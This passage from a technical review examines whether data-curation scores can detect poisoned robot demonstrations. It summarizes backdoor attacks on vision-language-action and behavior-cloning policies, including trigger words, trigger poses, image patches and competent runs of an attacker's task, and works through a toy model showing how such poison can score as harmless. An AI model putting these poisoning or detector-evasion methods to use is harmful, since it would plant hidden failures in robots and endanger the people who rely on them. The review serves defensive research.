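f = Σ γᵗ ℓₜ

where γ = 0.99 in the experiments. In a run of 200 steps, the first half carries about 73% of the weight. Li and colleagues give this figure as 42%, which can't be right, because the weights shrink at every step.

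**Propagated influence** adds a factor for the system's sensitivity to disturbances:

f = Σ γᵗ ‖Φₜ‖ ℓₜ

Here ‖Φₜ‖ is the largest factor by which a small disturbance at the start could have grown by step t, given both the physics and the controller's reactions. Over 20 steps, a disturbance multiplied by 1.1 at each step grows to 6.7 times its original size, while one multiplied by 0.9 shrinks to 0.12 times its original size.

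This weighting measures growth before step t, but the damage from an error at step t depends on what happens afterwards. In an unstable system, the last steps can therefore get the most weight, even though errors there have the least time to spread.

The combined IF-CPS score is the average of the three influences, each rescaled to a range from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues approximate the inverse Hessian with an iterative solver that they stop after five steps. With the step size in their error analysis, five steps can amplify the flattest directions at most five times as much as the steepest one, while the exact inverse might amplify them far more. The scores may therefore be closer to gradient dot products than to true influences.

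### Good separation, sometimes in the wrong direction

Li and colleagues tested the scores on six simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), controlling a pendulum, landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), flying a quadrotor in a figure eight, keeping several rooms at a comfortable temperature (HVAC), and running a chemical reactor (CSTR). Each controller was a small network trained on 100 demonstrations, of which 5% to 20% were faulty. Each cell gives the AUROC of standard influence, then that of IF-CPS, both averaged over three seeds.

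| Task | 5% faulty | 10% faulty | 15% faulty | 20% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.07 / 0.45 | 0.63 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.37 / 0.73 |
| Pendulum | 0.72 / 1.00 | 0.63 / 1.00 | 0.24 / 0.53 | 0.27 / 0.67 |
| LunarLander | 0.42 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.40 / 0.55 | 0.31 / 0.67 |
| Quadrotor | 0.00 / 0.40 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 1.00 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
| HVAC | 0.34 / 0.73 | 0.50 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.73 | 0.57 / 0.73 |
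| CSTR | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.33 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.75 |

Li and colleagues count 18 wins, 2 ties and 4 losses for IF-CPS, but their table shows 20 wins, 3 ties and 1 loss, by 0.01 on LunarLander. Their count understates their result, but with three seeds per cell, many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

Standard influence does badly. In 11 of the 24 cells its AUROC is below 0.5, which means it usually ranked faulty demonstrations as less harmful than good ones. On the quadrotor with 5% faulty data, it ranked every faulty demonstration as less harmful than every good one in all three seeds. The choice of f might explain this. If the test run comes from the failing controller and its own actions serve as the reference, a faulty demonstration that teaches the same mistakes lowers the prediction error and looks helpful. This is only a guess, because Li and colleagues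 don't specify where the reference actions come from.

Several average AUROCs for the quadrotor and the reactor are 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what two seeds at 1 and one seed at 0 would produce. If so, the score separates faulty from good demonstrations perfectly with every seed, but with one of the three it ranks the faulty ones as better. A curator with a single dataset couldn't tell whether the ranking was reversed, and might remove only good demonstrations.

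IF-CPS did best with 5% or 10% faulty data and was less reliable above that. On the pendulum, its AUROC fell from 1.00 at 10% to 0.53 at 15%. Li and colleagues suspect that more faulty data distorts the Hessian estimate, but they didn't test this.

None of the three variants was best on every task. With 10% faulty data, safety influence scored highest of the three on the pendulum (0.93) and LunarLander (0.72), propagated influence on CartPole (0.85) and the quadrotor (0.70), and trajectory influence on HVAC (0.80) and the reactor (0.70). The combined score was higher than all three on four tasks and slightly lower than the best of them on LunarLander and the quadrotor.

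Twenty of the 100 demonstrations were faulty. Removing 30 at random would find 6 of them on average. With the same removal budget of 30%, IF-CPS found the following numbers of faulty demonstrations.

| Task | Faulty demonstrations found |
|---|---|
| LunarLander | 12 |
| Pendulum | 13 |
| CartPole | 14 |
| HVAC | 15 |
| CSTR | 16 |
| Quadrotor | 20 |

These results are clearly better than chance, but some faulty demonstrations remain. On LunarLander, 8 of the 70 demonstrations left are faulty, so the faulty share falls from 20% to 11%, and the curator also loses 18 good ones.

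The quadrotor result looks inconsistent with its average AUROC of 0.67 at the same share of faulty data, probably because it comes from a single seed with a perfect ranking. If the other two seeds had AUROCs of 1 and 0, the average result over all three would be about 13 of 20.

Li and colleagues also plot runs of retrained controllers on CartPole, the quadrotor and the reactor. Removing the 30% of demonstrations with the worst scores brought these runs much closer to the expert's, but Li and colleagues give no success rates that can be compared with those in Bedi's studies.

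IF-CPS calls the faulty demonstrations "poisoned", but they are at most poison that degrades the controller, not a backdoor. Li and colleagues describe no trigger, and the controllers trained on the faulty data misbehave in ordinary runs. The method also needs a test run that shows the violation.

### Earlier work on adversarial demonstrations

Researchers considered hostile demonstrators before most current curation scores existed. They generally built the defense into training and made some assumption about how much of the data was bad.

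In *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021) give each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1 while training the policy. The weights must add up to the minimum number of demonstrations the user is willing to trust. Training shifts weight toward demonstrations that add little randomness to the policy. In a small grid world with two correct demonstrations and one adversarial demonstration, the method gave the adversarial one a weight of zero.

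It could also reject three random demonstrations when only two were correct, because random actions add a lot of uncertainty. Consistently wrong demonstrations are a harder case because, as with DemInf, what counts as good depends on the majority of the demonstrations. When Hussein and colleagues swapped the expert's actions for their opposites on two simple control tasks, the policy became little better than random once these demonstrations outnumbered the correct ones.

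Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, let an adversary change any share ε of the recorded steps that is less than half. Their method randomly divides the steps into small batches and, at each update, trains only on the batch with the median loss (strictly, the median difference in loss between two competing policies). The batch size is at most 1/(3ε), so if 10% of the steps are corrupted, each batch has at most three steps.

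The reason for this limit is that εN of the N steps are corrupted, and each can spoil only one batch. There are at least 3εN batches, so at least two thirds of them are clean. On four simulated walking and running tasks with up to 20% of the actions corrupted, the resulting policies performed almost as well as policies trained on clean data. The theoretical guarantee concerns average error over the situations the expert encounters, so it doesn't cover a cue that never appears in them.

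*Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) does not assume that most of the data is good, but its method needs a set of guaranteed clean demonstrations and rewards that show how well each demonstration went. The experiments altered 30%, 60% or 90% of the demonstrations for LunarLander. The method splits every demonstration into two or three parts and compares each part with the clean set, using the overlap in states and actions and the distance between the paths. A classifier then accepts or rejects each part, but the method keeps a rejected part if it earned nearly as much reward as the clean ones, since it may show a new but valid way of doing the task.

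Altering 30% of the demonstrations did not hurt the policy's performance, even without repair. When 60% or 90% were altered, the policy's median reward fell from around 270 to as low as −549, and repair brought it back to at least 255. But in many of these cases the classifier rejected every part of the altered demonstrations, so the policy probably learned from the clean set alone. Dasgupta expects that a smart adversary would notice the attacks failing and design new demonstrations to get past the classifier.

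## What poisoned robot demonstrations look like to a scoring tool

The planted faults in these tests usually showed up in ordinary runs of the trained policy. Backdoor poison often makes up a smaller share of the data than these faults did, and the policy misbehaves only when the trigger is present. In some published attacks, the poisoned episodes would look wrong to anyone who watched the video, while in others they contain only correct actions.

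### A frozen arm and an odd word

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, poisoned SmolVLA, a small open VLA available through the LeRobot library. They recorded a low-cost arm placing a Lego brick on a black square, then trained the model on 320 clean episodes plus zero, one or three poisoned ones. In the poisoned episodes, the instruction contains the word "!Imperio", the camera image never changes, and every action commands the same joint position. They tested each policy in 30 rollouts with ordinary instructions and 90 with the trigger word.

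| Poisoned episodes | Success without the word | Success with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0.0% |

With three poisoned episodes, the word made the arm lock into the planted position. This happened whether the word came at the beginning, middle or end of the instruction, even though it always came first in the training data. With one poisoned episode, the arm still made plausible movements but rarely finished the task.

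The top row of the table shows that the word nearly halved the success of a policy that had never seen any poison, probably because the instruction no longer resembled its training data. The single poisoned episode can therefore explain at most the fall from 27.8% to 6.7%. Bühler and Schutera also trained only one policy per dataset, so some of that fall could be ordinary variation between training runs. The result for three episodes is more convincing because the arm did exactly what the poison had trained it to do.

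A curator who knew what to look for could find these episodes easily. Nothing moves in the video, the command never changes, and the arm never reaches the commanded position. The trigger word would also stand out in a list of the words used in the instructions. But only three of the 323 episodes are poisoned, so someone who watches 20 at random has a 17.5% chance of seeing at least one.

A trigger word can also be ordinary. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several attacks on VLAs, including one triggered by the word "carefully". In that attack, the arm stayed still in about 95% of triggered runs, averaged over three models.

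It isn't clear how many poisoned episodes an attack on a larger dataset would need. Bühler and Schutera calculate that 1% of a LeRobot community collection with 22,900 episodes would be about 230. They also cite a study of language models in which 250 poisoned samples were enough to poison models of very different sizes. If robot policies behave similarly, the share of poisoned episodes an attack needs could shrink as datasets grow, and random spot checks would become even less useful.

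### An unusual starting pose

In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the arm's joint positions at the start of a run as the trigger, instead of something in the instruction or the scene. They tested five real-robot tasks, such as opening a drawer and inserting a peg, with 100 demonstrations per task, and poisoned 10% of the data for each. The attacker only needs access to the data and doesn't have to know which model the victim will train, but someone has to put the robot in the trigger pose later. Guo and colleagues suggest that a maintenance technician could do this.

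They trained five kinds of policy on each task. With the trigger, the policies failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of runs, and any failure counted as a success for the attack. Without it, their success rate fell by at most 3.7 percentage points. The main results don't show how often an unpoisoned policy fails from the same pose, and the SmolVLA experiment shows why this comparison matters.

The simulated results show the problem. On LIBERO's long tasks, a poisoned ACT policy (a small model that predicts actions in chunks) had an "attack success rate" of 45.7%. But the same policy failed in 51.7% of runs without the trigger, so there is no sign that the trigger did anything. On the real arm, the policies failed far more often with the trigger than without it, so either the backdoor works there or the trigger pose is difficult for any policy.

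The poisoned actions are wrong but not erratic. When Guo and colleagues poisoned SmolVLA with random wrong actions, the attack succeeded in 68% to 76% of triggered runs, and clean success was only 69% to 79%. When the wrong actions followed a consistent pattern, both figures were about 90%. An attacker therefore has good reason to avoid erratic motion, the kind of fault that many curation scores detect best.

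These demonstrations could still leave two traces. About 10% start from the trigger pose, and they would cluster in the recorded joint positions if the trigger pose differs from normal starting poses more than those poses differ from each other. Guo and colleagues favored small pose changes so that a person wouldn't notice them, but a small change can still be obvious in the recorded positions. They also changed the action labels of existing recordings, so the commanded actions may not match the movement in the video.

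None of the three defenses tested checked for either trace. Pruning neurons from the trained model left attack success above 90%, and compressing the camera images to half quality left it at 86%. Semantic Shield, which steers a model's visual attention toward meaningful parts of the image, lowered attack success from 90.0% to 89.7% on average. The two image-based defenses were unlikely to work because the trigger is not in the image.

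Guo and colleagues also propose using the same technique as a watermark. The owner of a dataset could plant a few such demonstrations and later check whether somebody else's model had trained on them. So a planted demonstration is not always evidence of an attack, but a robot trained on it could still misbehave if it happened to start in the trigger pose.

### A competent run of another task

Some poisoned demonstrations show a task done well, but not the task in the instruction. In an attack of this kind, BackdoorVLA, Li and colleagues poisoned 4% of the data. Each poisoned demonstration has an extra object in the scene, an extra phrase in the instruction, and the actions for a different task. On a real arm, for example, the object and phrase together triggered the robot to put a piece of fried chicken on a plate in one trained version of the attack and in a rubbish can in another.

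An attack counted as successful only if the robot completed the attacker's task. In simulation, this happened in an average of 58.4% of triggered runs. The rate was 75.4% for OpenVLA, 51.6% for SpatialVLA and 48.2% for π₀-FAST. On the real arm, the attack succeeded in 50% of triggered runs, and the robot completed its intended task in 60% of runs without the trigger.

Poisoning a larger share of the demonstrations didn't reliably make the attack more successful. For OpenVLA, raising the share from 2% to 4% increased average attack success from 61.1% to 75.4%, but raising it to 10% added only 0.4 points. For π₀-FAST, going from 4% to 10% slightly reduced attack success. The phrase alone worked better than the object alone (66.7% versus 46.2%) and better than both together, so a check for strange objects only could miss the stronger version of this attack.

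BackdoorVLA trains the model on an ordinary mixture of clean and poisoned data, so in principle a contributor could carry out the attack through the data alone. But Li and colleagues chose the number of training steps for each model partly because the attack worked well at that point, and its success declined with longer training. A contributor can't control when the victim stops training, so the attack might do worse in practice.

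A poisoned demonstration is hard to detect from the motion alone, because the same motion would be a good demonstration under the right instruction. The evidence is the mismatch between the instruction and the behavior. A reviewer who reads "put the blue cup on the plate" and watches the arm carry chicken to a bin would notice immediately. Checking the wording alone is less reliable. Li and colleagues asked a language model to flag suspicious instructions while the robot was running, and the attack on OpenVLA still succeeded in 54.7% of cases, even though the trigger phrase was the word "magic" between asterisks.

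### When the attacker also controls the training

Scoring a dataset can help only if the user has the poisoned data. Some attackers train the model themselves and publish it, so anyone who downloads the model gets the backdoor but not the demonstrations used to create it.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this stronger attacker in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*. In one LIBERO suite of 500 demonstrations, they replaced five with competent runs in which the arm puts a cup, which is the trigger, on a plate regardless of the instruction. The attacker has full access to the model and uses it to adjust the cup's appearance. The attacker also trains separate sets of parameters on the clean and poisoned data, then merges them.

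Huang and colleagues compared this with BackdoorVLA and an earlier method, GoBA, two attacks that use ordinary training on the mixed data. All three attacks used a 1% poisoning rate. The table shows results for OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA.

| Attack | Attacker's task completed | Instructed task failed with trigger | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0.0% | 5.6% | 97.6% |
| GoBA, ordinary training | 7.6% | 93.6% | 86.2% |
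| BackdoorVLA, ordinary training | 14.8% | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Huang and colleagues, controlled training | 86.4% | 96.2% | 95.2% |

Under ordinary training, five poisoned demonstrations were enough to make the robot fail at its instructed task, but it rarely completed the attacker's task. It nearly always approached the cup, then usually failed at a later stage, such as releasing the cup or placing it stably. The headline figure of 86.4% is therefore a poor guide to what a contributor could achieve by uploading five demonstrations, though five might be enough for a contributor who only wants the robot to fail.

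The ordinary policies started from a general pretrained model, while the controlled attack started from one that had already learned the clean tasks. This could explain part of the difference in clean success. On two other suites, one of the ordinary attacks lowered clean success by more than 30 points, which a developer would probably notice.

The boundary between the two kinds of attacker also isn't sharp. With the adjusted cup but a single shared set of parameters, 68.8% of triggered runs completed the attacker's task. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the data, and some of it might survive if a victim did the training, though Huang and colleagues didn't test that.

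Huang and colleagues also measured whether clean and poisoned examples pulled the model in different directions. When both updated the same parameters, their gradients conflicted in 68% of comparisons, but the average cosine similarity was only −0.10. Poisoned gradients therefore don't simply oppose clean ones, which matters for scores based on gradient agreement.

The controlled attack also worked on a real arm, with two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones. The robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 triggered trials and failed the instructed task in 72. Without the trigger it succeeded in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for the unpoisoned policy.

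### Correct actions and altered images

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes the observations but not the recorded actions. Kalra, Datta and colleagues tested this in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) on a simulated racing car that chooses between five actions, including accelerating, braking and steering. The demonstrations came from a trained driving agent. The researchers put a red 3 × 3 pixel patch in the corner of some images in which the agent accelerated, so that the policy would learn to associate the patch with accelerating.

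The attack altered one in twenty of these images, or 2.31% of the dataset. The trained policy then accelerated in 96.5% of the images with a patch, compared with 30.8% for a policy trained on clean data. Its average reward on normal drives was 839, almost the same as the clean policy's 841. A less conspicuous patch of random noise gave 80.4% control and a reward of 837.

Since every action is correct, a score that uses only actions gives the same result before and after the poisoning. The patch occupies about 0.1% of the image, so it could disappear when a scoring tool compresses images to a few numbers. A direct search for repeated pixels would find it, because it has the same color and position each time and always accompanies the same action.

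Kalra and colleagues altered individual images rather than whole demonstrations, and these images could be spread across the dataset. If each demonstration contained a few of them, removing the worst-ranked tenth of the demonstrations would leave most of the poison in place, however good the ranking was.

Test drives might miss the backdoor even if the patch occasionally appeared. Showing the patch at 100 random moments lowered average reward from 833 to 795, a difference that chance could nearly explain. Showing it when the car urgently needed another action lowered the reward to −4,732. The policy accelerates in both cases, but this does little harm on a straight road.

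These results may not carry over to robot arms, whose actions are continuous. An arm rarely repeats exactly the same command, so an attacker has no direct equivalent of "accelerate" to attach the patch to. A scripted agent's demonstrations are probably also more uniform than those of human operators.

### The traces side by side

Some attackers design their poison to keep the arm's motion smooth, as Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) did in *SILENT DRIFT*, so passing a smoothness check is weak evidence that a demonstration is safe. The table includes their attack. Parentheses give the clean success of an unpoisoned policy where the papers report it.

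| Attack | Poisoned share | Recorded actions | Visible trace | Effect of the trigger | Clean success | Defenses tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | 0.9% of episodes | Wrong and constant | Odd word, still image | Task success falls to 0% | About 50% (about 50%) | None |
| Guo and colleagues | 10% of demonstrations | Wrong but consistent | Shared starting pose | Task fails in 89.5–98.3% of runs | 78.6–97.1% (80.4–100%) | Pruning, image compression, Semantic Shield; little effect |
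| Li and colleagues, BackdoorVLA | 4% of demonstrations | Correct for another task | Extra object and phrase, behavior contradicts instruction | Attacker's task completed in 58.4% of runs | 75% on average | Input filters and added noise at run time; weak, or stopped the robot working |
| Huang and colleagues, with control of training | 1% of demonstrations | Correct for another task | Extra object, behavior contradicts instruction | Attacker's task completed in 86.4% of runs | 95.2% (97.6%) | Clean fine-tuning, image compression, blur; 72.6–77.4% attack success remained |
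| Kalra and colleagues | 2.3% of images | Correct | Small patch in one corner | Chosen action in 96.5% of images | Reward 839 (841) | None |
| Xu and colleagues, SilentDrift | About 2% of episodes | Slightly wrong near the object | Red dot as the arm approaches | Task success falls by 93.2% in relative terms | 95.3% (96.6%) | None reported |

None of these six papers reports testing a filter on the training demonstrations. The defenses in the table act on the model or its inputs, so their failures don't show that screening the data would also fail.

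The figures for the trigger's effect aren't comparable between rows, because making a robot fail is much easier than making it complete another task. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests of GoBA, the robot failed the instructed task in 94.2% of triggered runs but completed the attacker's task in only 35.6%.

Even when clean success falls, the drop is a poor warning sign. A developer would need about 940 rollouts of each policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 95.2% from 97.6% at the usual 5% significance level. The developer would also need an unpoisoned policy for comparison, which requires already knowing which demonstrations are clean.

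## Why a poisoned demonstration can score as harmless

If a backdoor barely shows in ordinary rollouts, a curation score that depends on those rollouts may miss it too. Nobody appears to have tested this. The six attack papers did not screen the training demonstrations, and tests of curation scores have used other kinds of bad data. CuraEval, by Xu and colleagues, used demonstrations from operators of mixed skill, and RoboDrop, by Xu and colleagues, used corrupted or clumsy recordings. IF-CPS comes closest, because Li and colleagues planted faulty demonstrations in control tasks and searched for them with influence functions, but those faults had no trigger.

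Recent defenses against robot backdoors mostly work while the robot is running. *TMT* (2026) detects triggered behavior, and *TrustVLA* (2026) monitors the model's internal state and repairs the part of the image that seems responsible. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) removes suspicious regions from the camera image before the policy sees it. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) poisons 30% of its demonstrations and compares its defense with other test-time methods. Bühler and Schutera leave dataset auditing to future work and say it is an open question how few poisoned episodes an auditor could detect.

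Any claim about how curation scores treat a robot backdoor is therefore an inference from how the scores are calculated. Experiments on other kinds of models support some of these inferences.

### A backdoor in a two-parameter policy

Suppose a policy computes a single number, its action a, from two inputs:

a = w₁x + w₂t

Here x describes the scene, and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. Each of the 50 demonstrations has two steps, one at x = +1 and one at x = −1. In the 48 clean demonstrations, t = 0 and the operator's action equals x. In the two poisoned ones, t = 1 and the action is x + 2, so the arm responds to the scene as usual but always moves too far in one direction.

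Training minimizes half the squared error, averaged over the 100 steps, plus a ridge penalty that discourages large parameters:

R = average of ½(w₁x + w₂t − a)² + ½ · 0.01 · (w₁² + w₂²)

Wherever t = 1, x is +1 as often as −1. The two inputs are therefore uncorrelated, and each parameter has its own solution. The averages of x² and xa are both 1, which gives

w₁ = 1/(1 + 0.01) = 0.990

Only four steps have t = 1, and their actions are 3, 1, 3 and 1. The average of t² is 0.04 and the average of ta is 0.08, so

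w₂ = 0.08/(0.04 + 0.01) = 1.6

At x = 1, the policy outputs 0.990 without the trigger, almost exactly the correct action, and 2.59 with it. If all 50 demonstrations had been clean, w₁ would still be 0.990, so testing without the trigger could not distinguish this policy from one trained only on clean demonstrations.

A demonstration's influence depends on the gradient of its loss, summed over its two steps. At a clean step, the error is −0.0099x, so the slope in w₁ is −0.0099, or −0.0198 for the whole demonstration. At a poisoned step, the error is −0.4 − 0.0099x. The −0.4 contributes −0.4 to the slope in w₁ at x = +1 and +0.4 at x = −1. These cancel, so the total is again −0.0198. In w₂, the −0.4 contributes −0.4 at each step, so the total slope is −0.8.

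The Hessian H has 1.01 and 0.05 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the test quantity f is the predicted action at x = 1 without the trigger, f depends only on w₁, and the influence of either demonstration is 0.0198/1.01 = 0.0196. With the trigger, f also depends on w₂, which adds 0.8/0.05 = 16 to the poisoned demonstration's influence.

| Demonstration | Slope in w₁ | Slope in w₂ | Influence without trigger | Influence with trigger |
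|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.0198 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Poisoned | −0.0198 | −0.8 | 0.0196 | 16.02 |

Without the trigger, the poisoned demonstration even looks mildly useful, because giving it more weight moves the prediction from 0.990 toward 1. CUPID averages over a demonstration's steps instead of summing over them, which would halve every influence in the table but not break the tie.

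The test quantity doesn't depend on what the poison changed. Retraining on any selection of these demonstrations also gives w₁ = 0.990, so even a perfectly accurate attribution method would produce the same tie.

### What makes the tie exact, and what breaks it

This clean result comes from several simplifications. The trigger has its own input, t, and its own parameter, and t is exactly zero in every ordinary scene. The poisoned demonstrations cover both values of x equally, and each adds the same constant to the correct response to x, so their errors cancel in w₁.

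In a real network, the trigger has no parameter of its own. The features that respond to a red sticker also respond a little to a red mug or a reflection. Suppose an ordinary test scene in the example has t = 0.1 because something in it resembles the trigger. The policy now outputs 1.15 instead of 0.990, and the poisoned demonstration's influence rises to 0.0196 + 0.1 × 16 = 1.62, about 80 times that of a clean one. A score that penalized movement past the correct action would detect the poisoned demonstration.

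Uneven coverage also breaks the tie. If both steps of each poisoned demonstration had x = +1 and an action of 3, w₁ would be 1.006, slightly too high. The poisoned demonstrations would have an influence of 0.163 on the action without the trigger, and the clean ones −0.013. Adding poisoned demonstrations would move the action further from the correct value, and adding clean ones would move it closer.

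Researchers disagree about how much poisoned and clean data interfere in a VLA. *ATAAT* (2026) argues that traditional backdoor methods fail on VLAs because the two objectives conflict so badly that training collapses. But several attacks have worked with ordinary training on mixed data, and Huang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of only −0.10 between the poisoned and clean gradients. A conflict that small could shift the ranking a little without reliably pushing the poisoned demonstrations to the bottom. An attacker who keeps poisoned and clean behavior well separated, so that the policy still succeeds under ordinary conditions, also brings the policy closer to the two-parameter case.

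### Rollouts and trusted sets without the trigger

If no rollout contains the trigger and the network keeps the backdoor separate from its normal behavior, poisoned and clean demonstrations have the same influence on every rollout. They therefore get the same CUPID and ATHENA scores, whether the rollouts succeed or fail. More rollouts make the estimate less noisy but can't distinguish poisoned demonstrations from clean ones. They could help in Bookshelf because every rollout there contained the misleading background. Demo-SCORE has a similar problem with poisoned demonstrations.

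A trusted set without the trigger gives the same result when the score is a plain gradient dot product. The gradient of a trusted demonstration is (−0.0198, 0), and its dot product with the gradient of either demonstration is 0.0004. DataMIL's scores for the two demonstrations would also be the same, since every subset of the data leads to the same loss on trusted demonstrations.

Scores that normalize gradients behave differently. QoQ, for example, compares the gradient directions of individual steps. In the example, every clean step has a cosine similarity of 1 with the trusted steps, while the two steps of a poisoned demonstration have similarities of 0.71 and −0.71, which average to 0. QoQ would perfectly separate the poisoned demonstrations from the clean ones, even though the trigger never appears in the trusted set.

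That is encouraging, but the example makes QoQ look better than it is. Its clean demonstrations are identical, so their gradients all point the same way, whereas real operators move the robot differently from one another. Lee and colleagues also take the best match anywhere in the trusted set, so in a long robot task a poisoned movement may match a trusted movement from a different phase. RoboDrop might do better here. If the closest trusted images show the same scene without the sticker, and the arm moves differently in them, the gradients could point in different directions.

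Looking at the dataset as a whole probably won't reveal a narrowly targeted attack. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that such attacks leave no trace in the overall data distribution, and they recommend identifying in advance which test examples are easiest to poison and protecting those. They were able to sort examples by vulnerability using only information from a clean model. A curator of robot demonstrations could similarly look for the scenes or objects an attacker could most easily exploit, but would need a clean policy to do so.

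### When the score is right and the demonstration is still poisoned

A clean-label poisoned demonstration, whose actions are all correct, can improve the policy's ordinary performance as much as an unaltered one. A score that measures usefulness for the task should therefore rank it highly, and estimating usefulness more accurately would not change that.

Selection can even favor such examples. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied active learning, in which a model repeatedly chooses new images for people to label, usually those it is least certain about. An attacker who could inspect the model altered 0.5% to 1% of the incoming images, left their true labels alone, and made them likely to be chosen. The attack succeeded in up to 94% of cases. These were small image classifiers, and few contributors of robot data would be able to inspect a buyer's current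 policy. But the weakness lies in the selection rule, and an attacker who knows how the rule selects examples can exploit it even with correctly labeled data.

Frozen episodes can score well under DemInf because it favors predictable actions. Suppose 3 of 323 equal-length episodes are frozen, as in the SmolVLA attack, and their constant command occurs nowhere else. If the scene also determines the command completely, each frozen step contributes log₂(323/3), or 6.8 bits, to the mutual information. DemInf's actual estimator uses nearest neighbors and clips extreme values, so the advantage would be smaller. But a curator who kept the most predictable demonstrations could easily keep all three.

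### Poison that stands out

A score may be able to detect poison that damages ordinary behavior. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, clean success was 11 points lower with GoBA than without poison. If the poison caused the extra failures, CUPID could have a chance of tracing them to it, given enough rollouts to observe them. IF-CPS also found planted faults far more often than chance, though the controllers in that test failed visibly.

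Poisoned demonstrations can also be detected when the instruction contradicts the motion. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) predicts the robot's task separately from each kind of data in a recording, and flags demonstrations whose label doesn't fit. The method gave the best overall detection in synthetic and real-robot tests. It targets labeling mistakes, but BackdoorVLA's demonstrations contain the same kind of mismatch. It might be less effective against an attacker because it assumes a fixed list of standard instructions and needs representations in which different behaviors lie far apart. It would find little in SILENT DRIFT, where the arm does the right task slightly wrong.

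Extreme influence values at individual steps can also reveal a poisoned demonstration, even when its total influence looks ordinary. In the two-parameter example, a clean demonstration's influence of 0.0196 is the sum of two steps at 0.0098 each. The poisoned demonstration reaches the same total with one step at +0.406 and another at −0.386. The quality term that Agia and colleagues added in CUPID-QUALITY penalizes this kind of spread, so it would detect the poisoned demonstration that CUPID misses here. It would also penalize good demonstrations that are unusual, as it did in the TuckBox task.

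A demonstration's influence on its own loss, called self-influence, separates poisoned demonstrations from clean ones even more sharply. Its magnitude is 12.8 for a poisoned demonstration and 0.0004 for a clean one, and measuring it doesn't require a test that contains the trigger. Koh and Liang used self-influence to find mislabeled emails. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for this practice by proving that, under a particular measure of distance, self-influence sets the limit on how sensitive attributions are to changes in the data.

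These signals weaken as the policy fits the poison more closely. The ridge penalty keeps w₂ at 1.6 instead of 2, which leaves an error of about 0.4 at each poisoned step. With a penalty of 0.0001, w₂ would be 1.995 and the two step influences would shrink to about ±0.005. That is still 50 times the clean value in this example, but ordinary differences between operators could easily hide it. The signals might be very small in a large model that has memorized its poisoned demonstrations.

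*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) defends text summarizers by looking for training examples with extreme influence. It measures each example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents, keeps the 20% with the largest absolute values, and passes those to a second filter based on meaning. The method assumes that poison must have an unusually large effect to create a lasting bias. This is plausible for a bias that shows up in ordinary documents, such as negative summaries of positive texts. But for a well-separated backdoor, influence on clean test data can also be ordinary in absolute value, as the table shows.

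Taking the absolute value of the score is still a sensible change for a security check. CUPID would rank a poisoned demonstration with an extremely positive score among the best in the dataset, though a person looking for outliers might watch it.

### Poisons that support one another

Even with the right test, ordinary influence can underestimate the effect of a repeated poison. Deleting one demonstration removes a weight of 1/100 from each of its steps, so an influence of 16.02 predicts that the action with the trigger present will fall by 0.16. Refitting without one poisoned demonstration actually lowers the action by 0.26. The remaining copy still produces most of the behavior, so w₂ falls only from 1.6 to 1.34. Removing both copies lowers the action by 1.6, five times the predicted 0.32.

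*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes a partial correction. An ordinary influence function treats the Hessian as fixed, although removing an example also removes its share of the curvature. The rescaled version recalculates the Hessian without the example but still adds up individual effects. In the two-parameter policy, it predicts a fall of 0.27 from removing one poisoned demonstration, which is close to the true value. It predicts a fall of 0.53 from removing both, only a third of the real effect.

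Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that adding rescaled influences works well when the contributions of different examples hardly overlap. Near-copies of the same poison violate that assumption because they all constrain the same parameters. The assumption is more reasonable for the varied data in the paper's experiments, which covered five binary classification tasks with images, text or sound. In those experiments, rescaled influence tracked the effect of retraining much better than ordinary influence, which usually predicted too small a change. On one dataset of cats and dogs, ordinary influence also ranked groups of examples in the wrong order.

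Rubinstein and Hopkins also planted a wrongly labeled image of a vehicle in the training data and estimated how removing it would change the prediction for that same image. The rescaled influence estimate was much closer to the actual change than the ordinary one. A detector that ignores predicted effects below some threshold could therefore miss such a poison with the ordinary estimate but catch it with the rescaled one. However, the experiment tested the image the poison was meant to affect, and they don't expect their method to be a secure general defense.

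### How often poison survives by chance

Suppose a dataset contains three poisoned demonstrations and the score carries no information about them. If the curator removes a share p of the data and the three scores are independent, the curator removes all three with probability p³, so at least one survives with probability 1 − p³. If the three are near-copies that always score alike, they all survive with probability 1 − p and are otherwise all removed.

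| Share removed | At least one survives, independent scores | At least one survives, scores alike |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 90% |
| Two thirds | 70.4% | 33% |

Discarding a tenth of the data is therefore almost useless against poison that the score doesn't detect. Discarding two thirds helps more, but it also removes two thirds of the clean demonstrations, and curators only occasionally find that a task tolerates this. A score has to be very good to give real protection, because removing all three poisoned demonstrations with a probability of 95% requires each to land in the discarded part with a probability of 98.3%, if the scores are independent.

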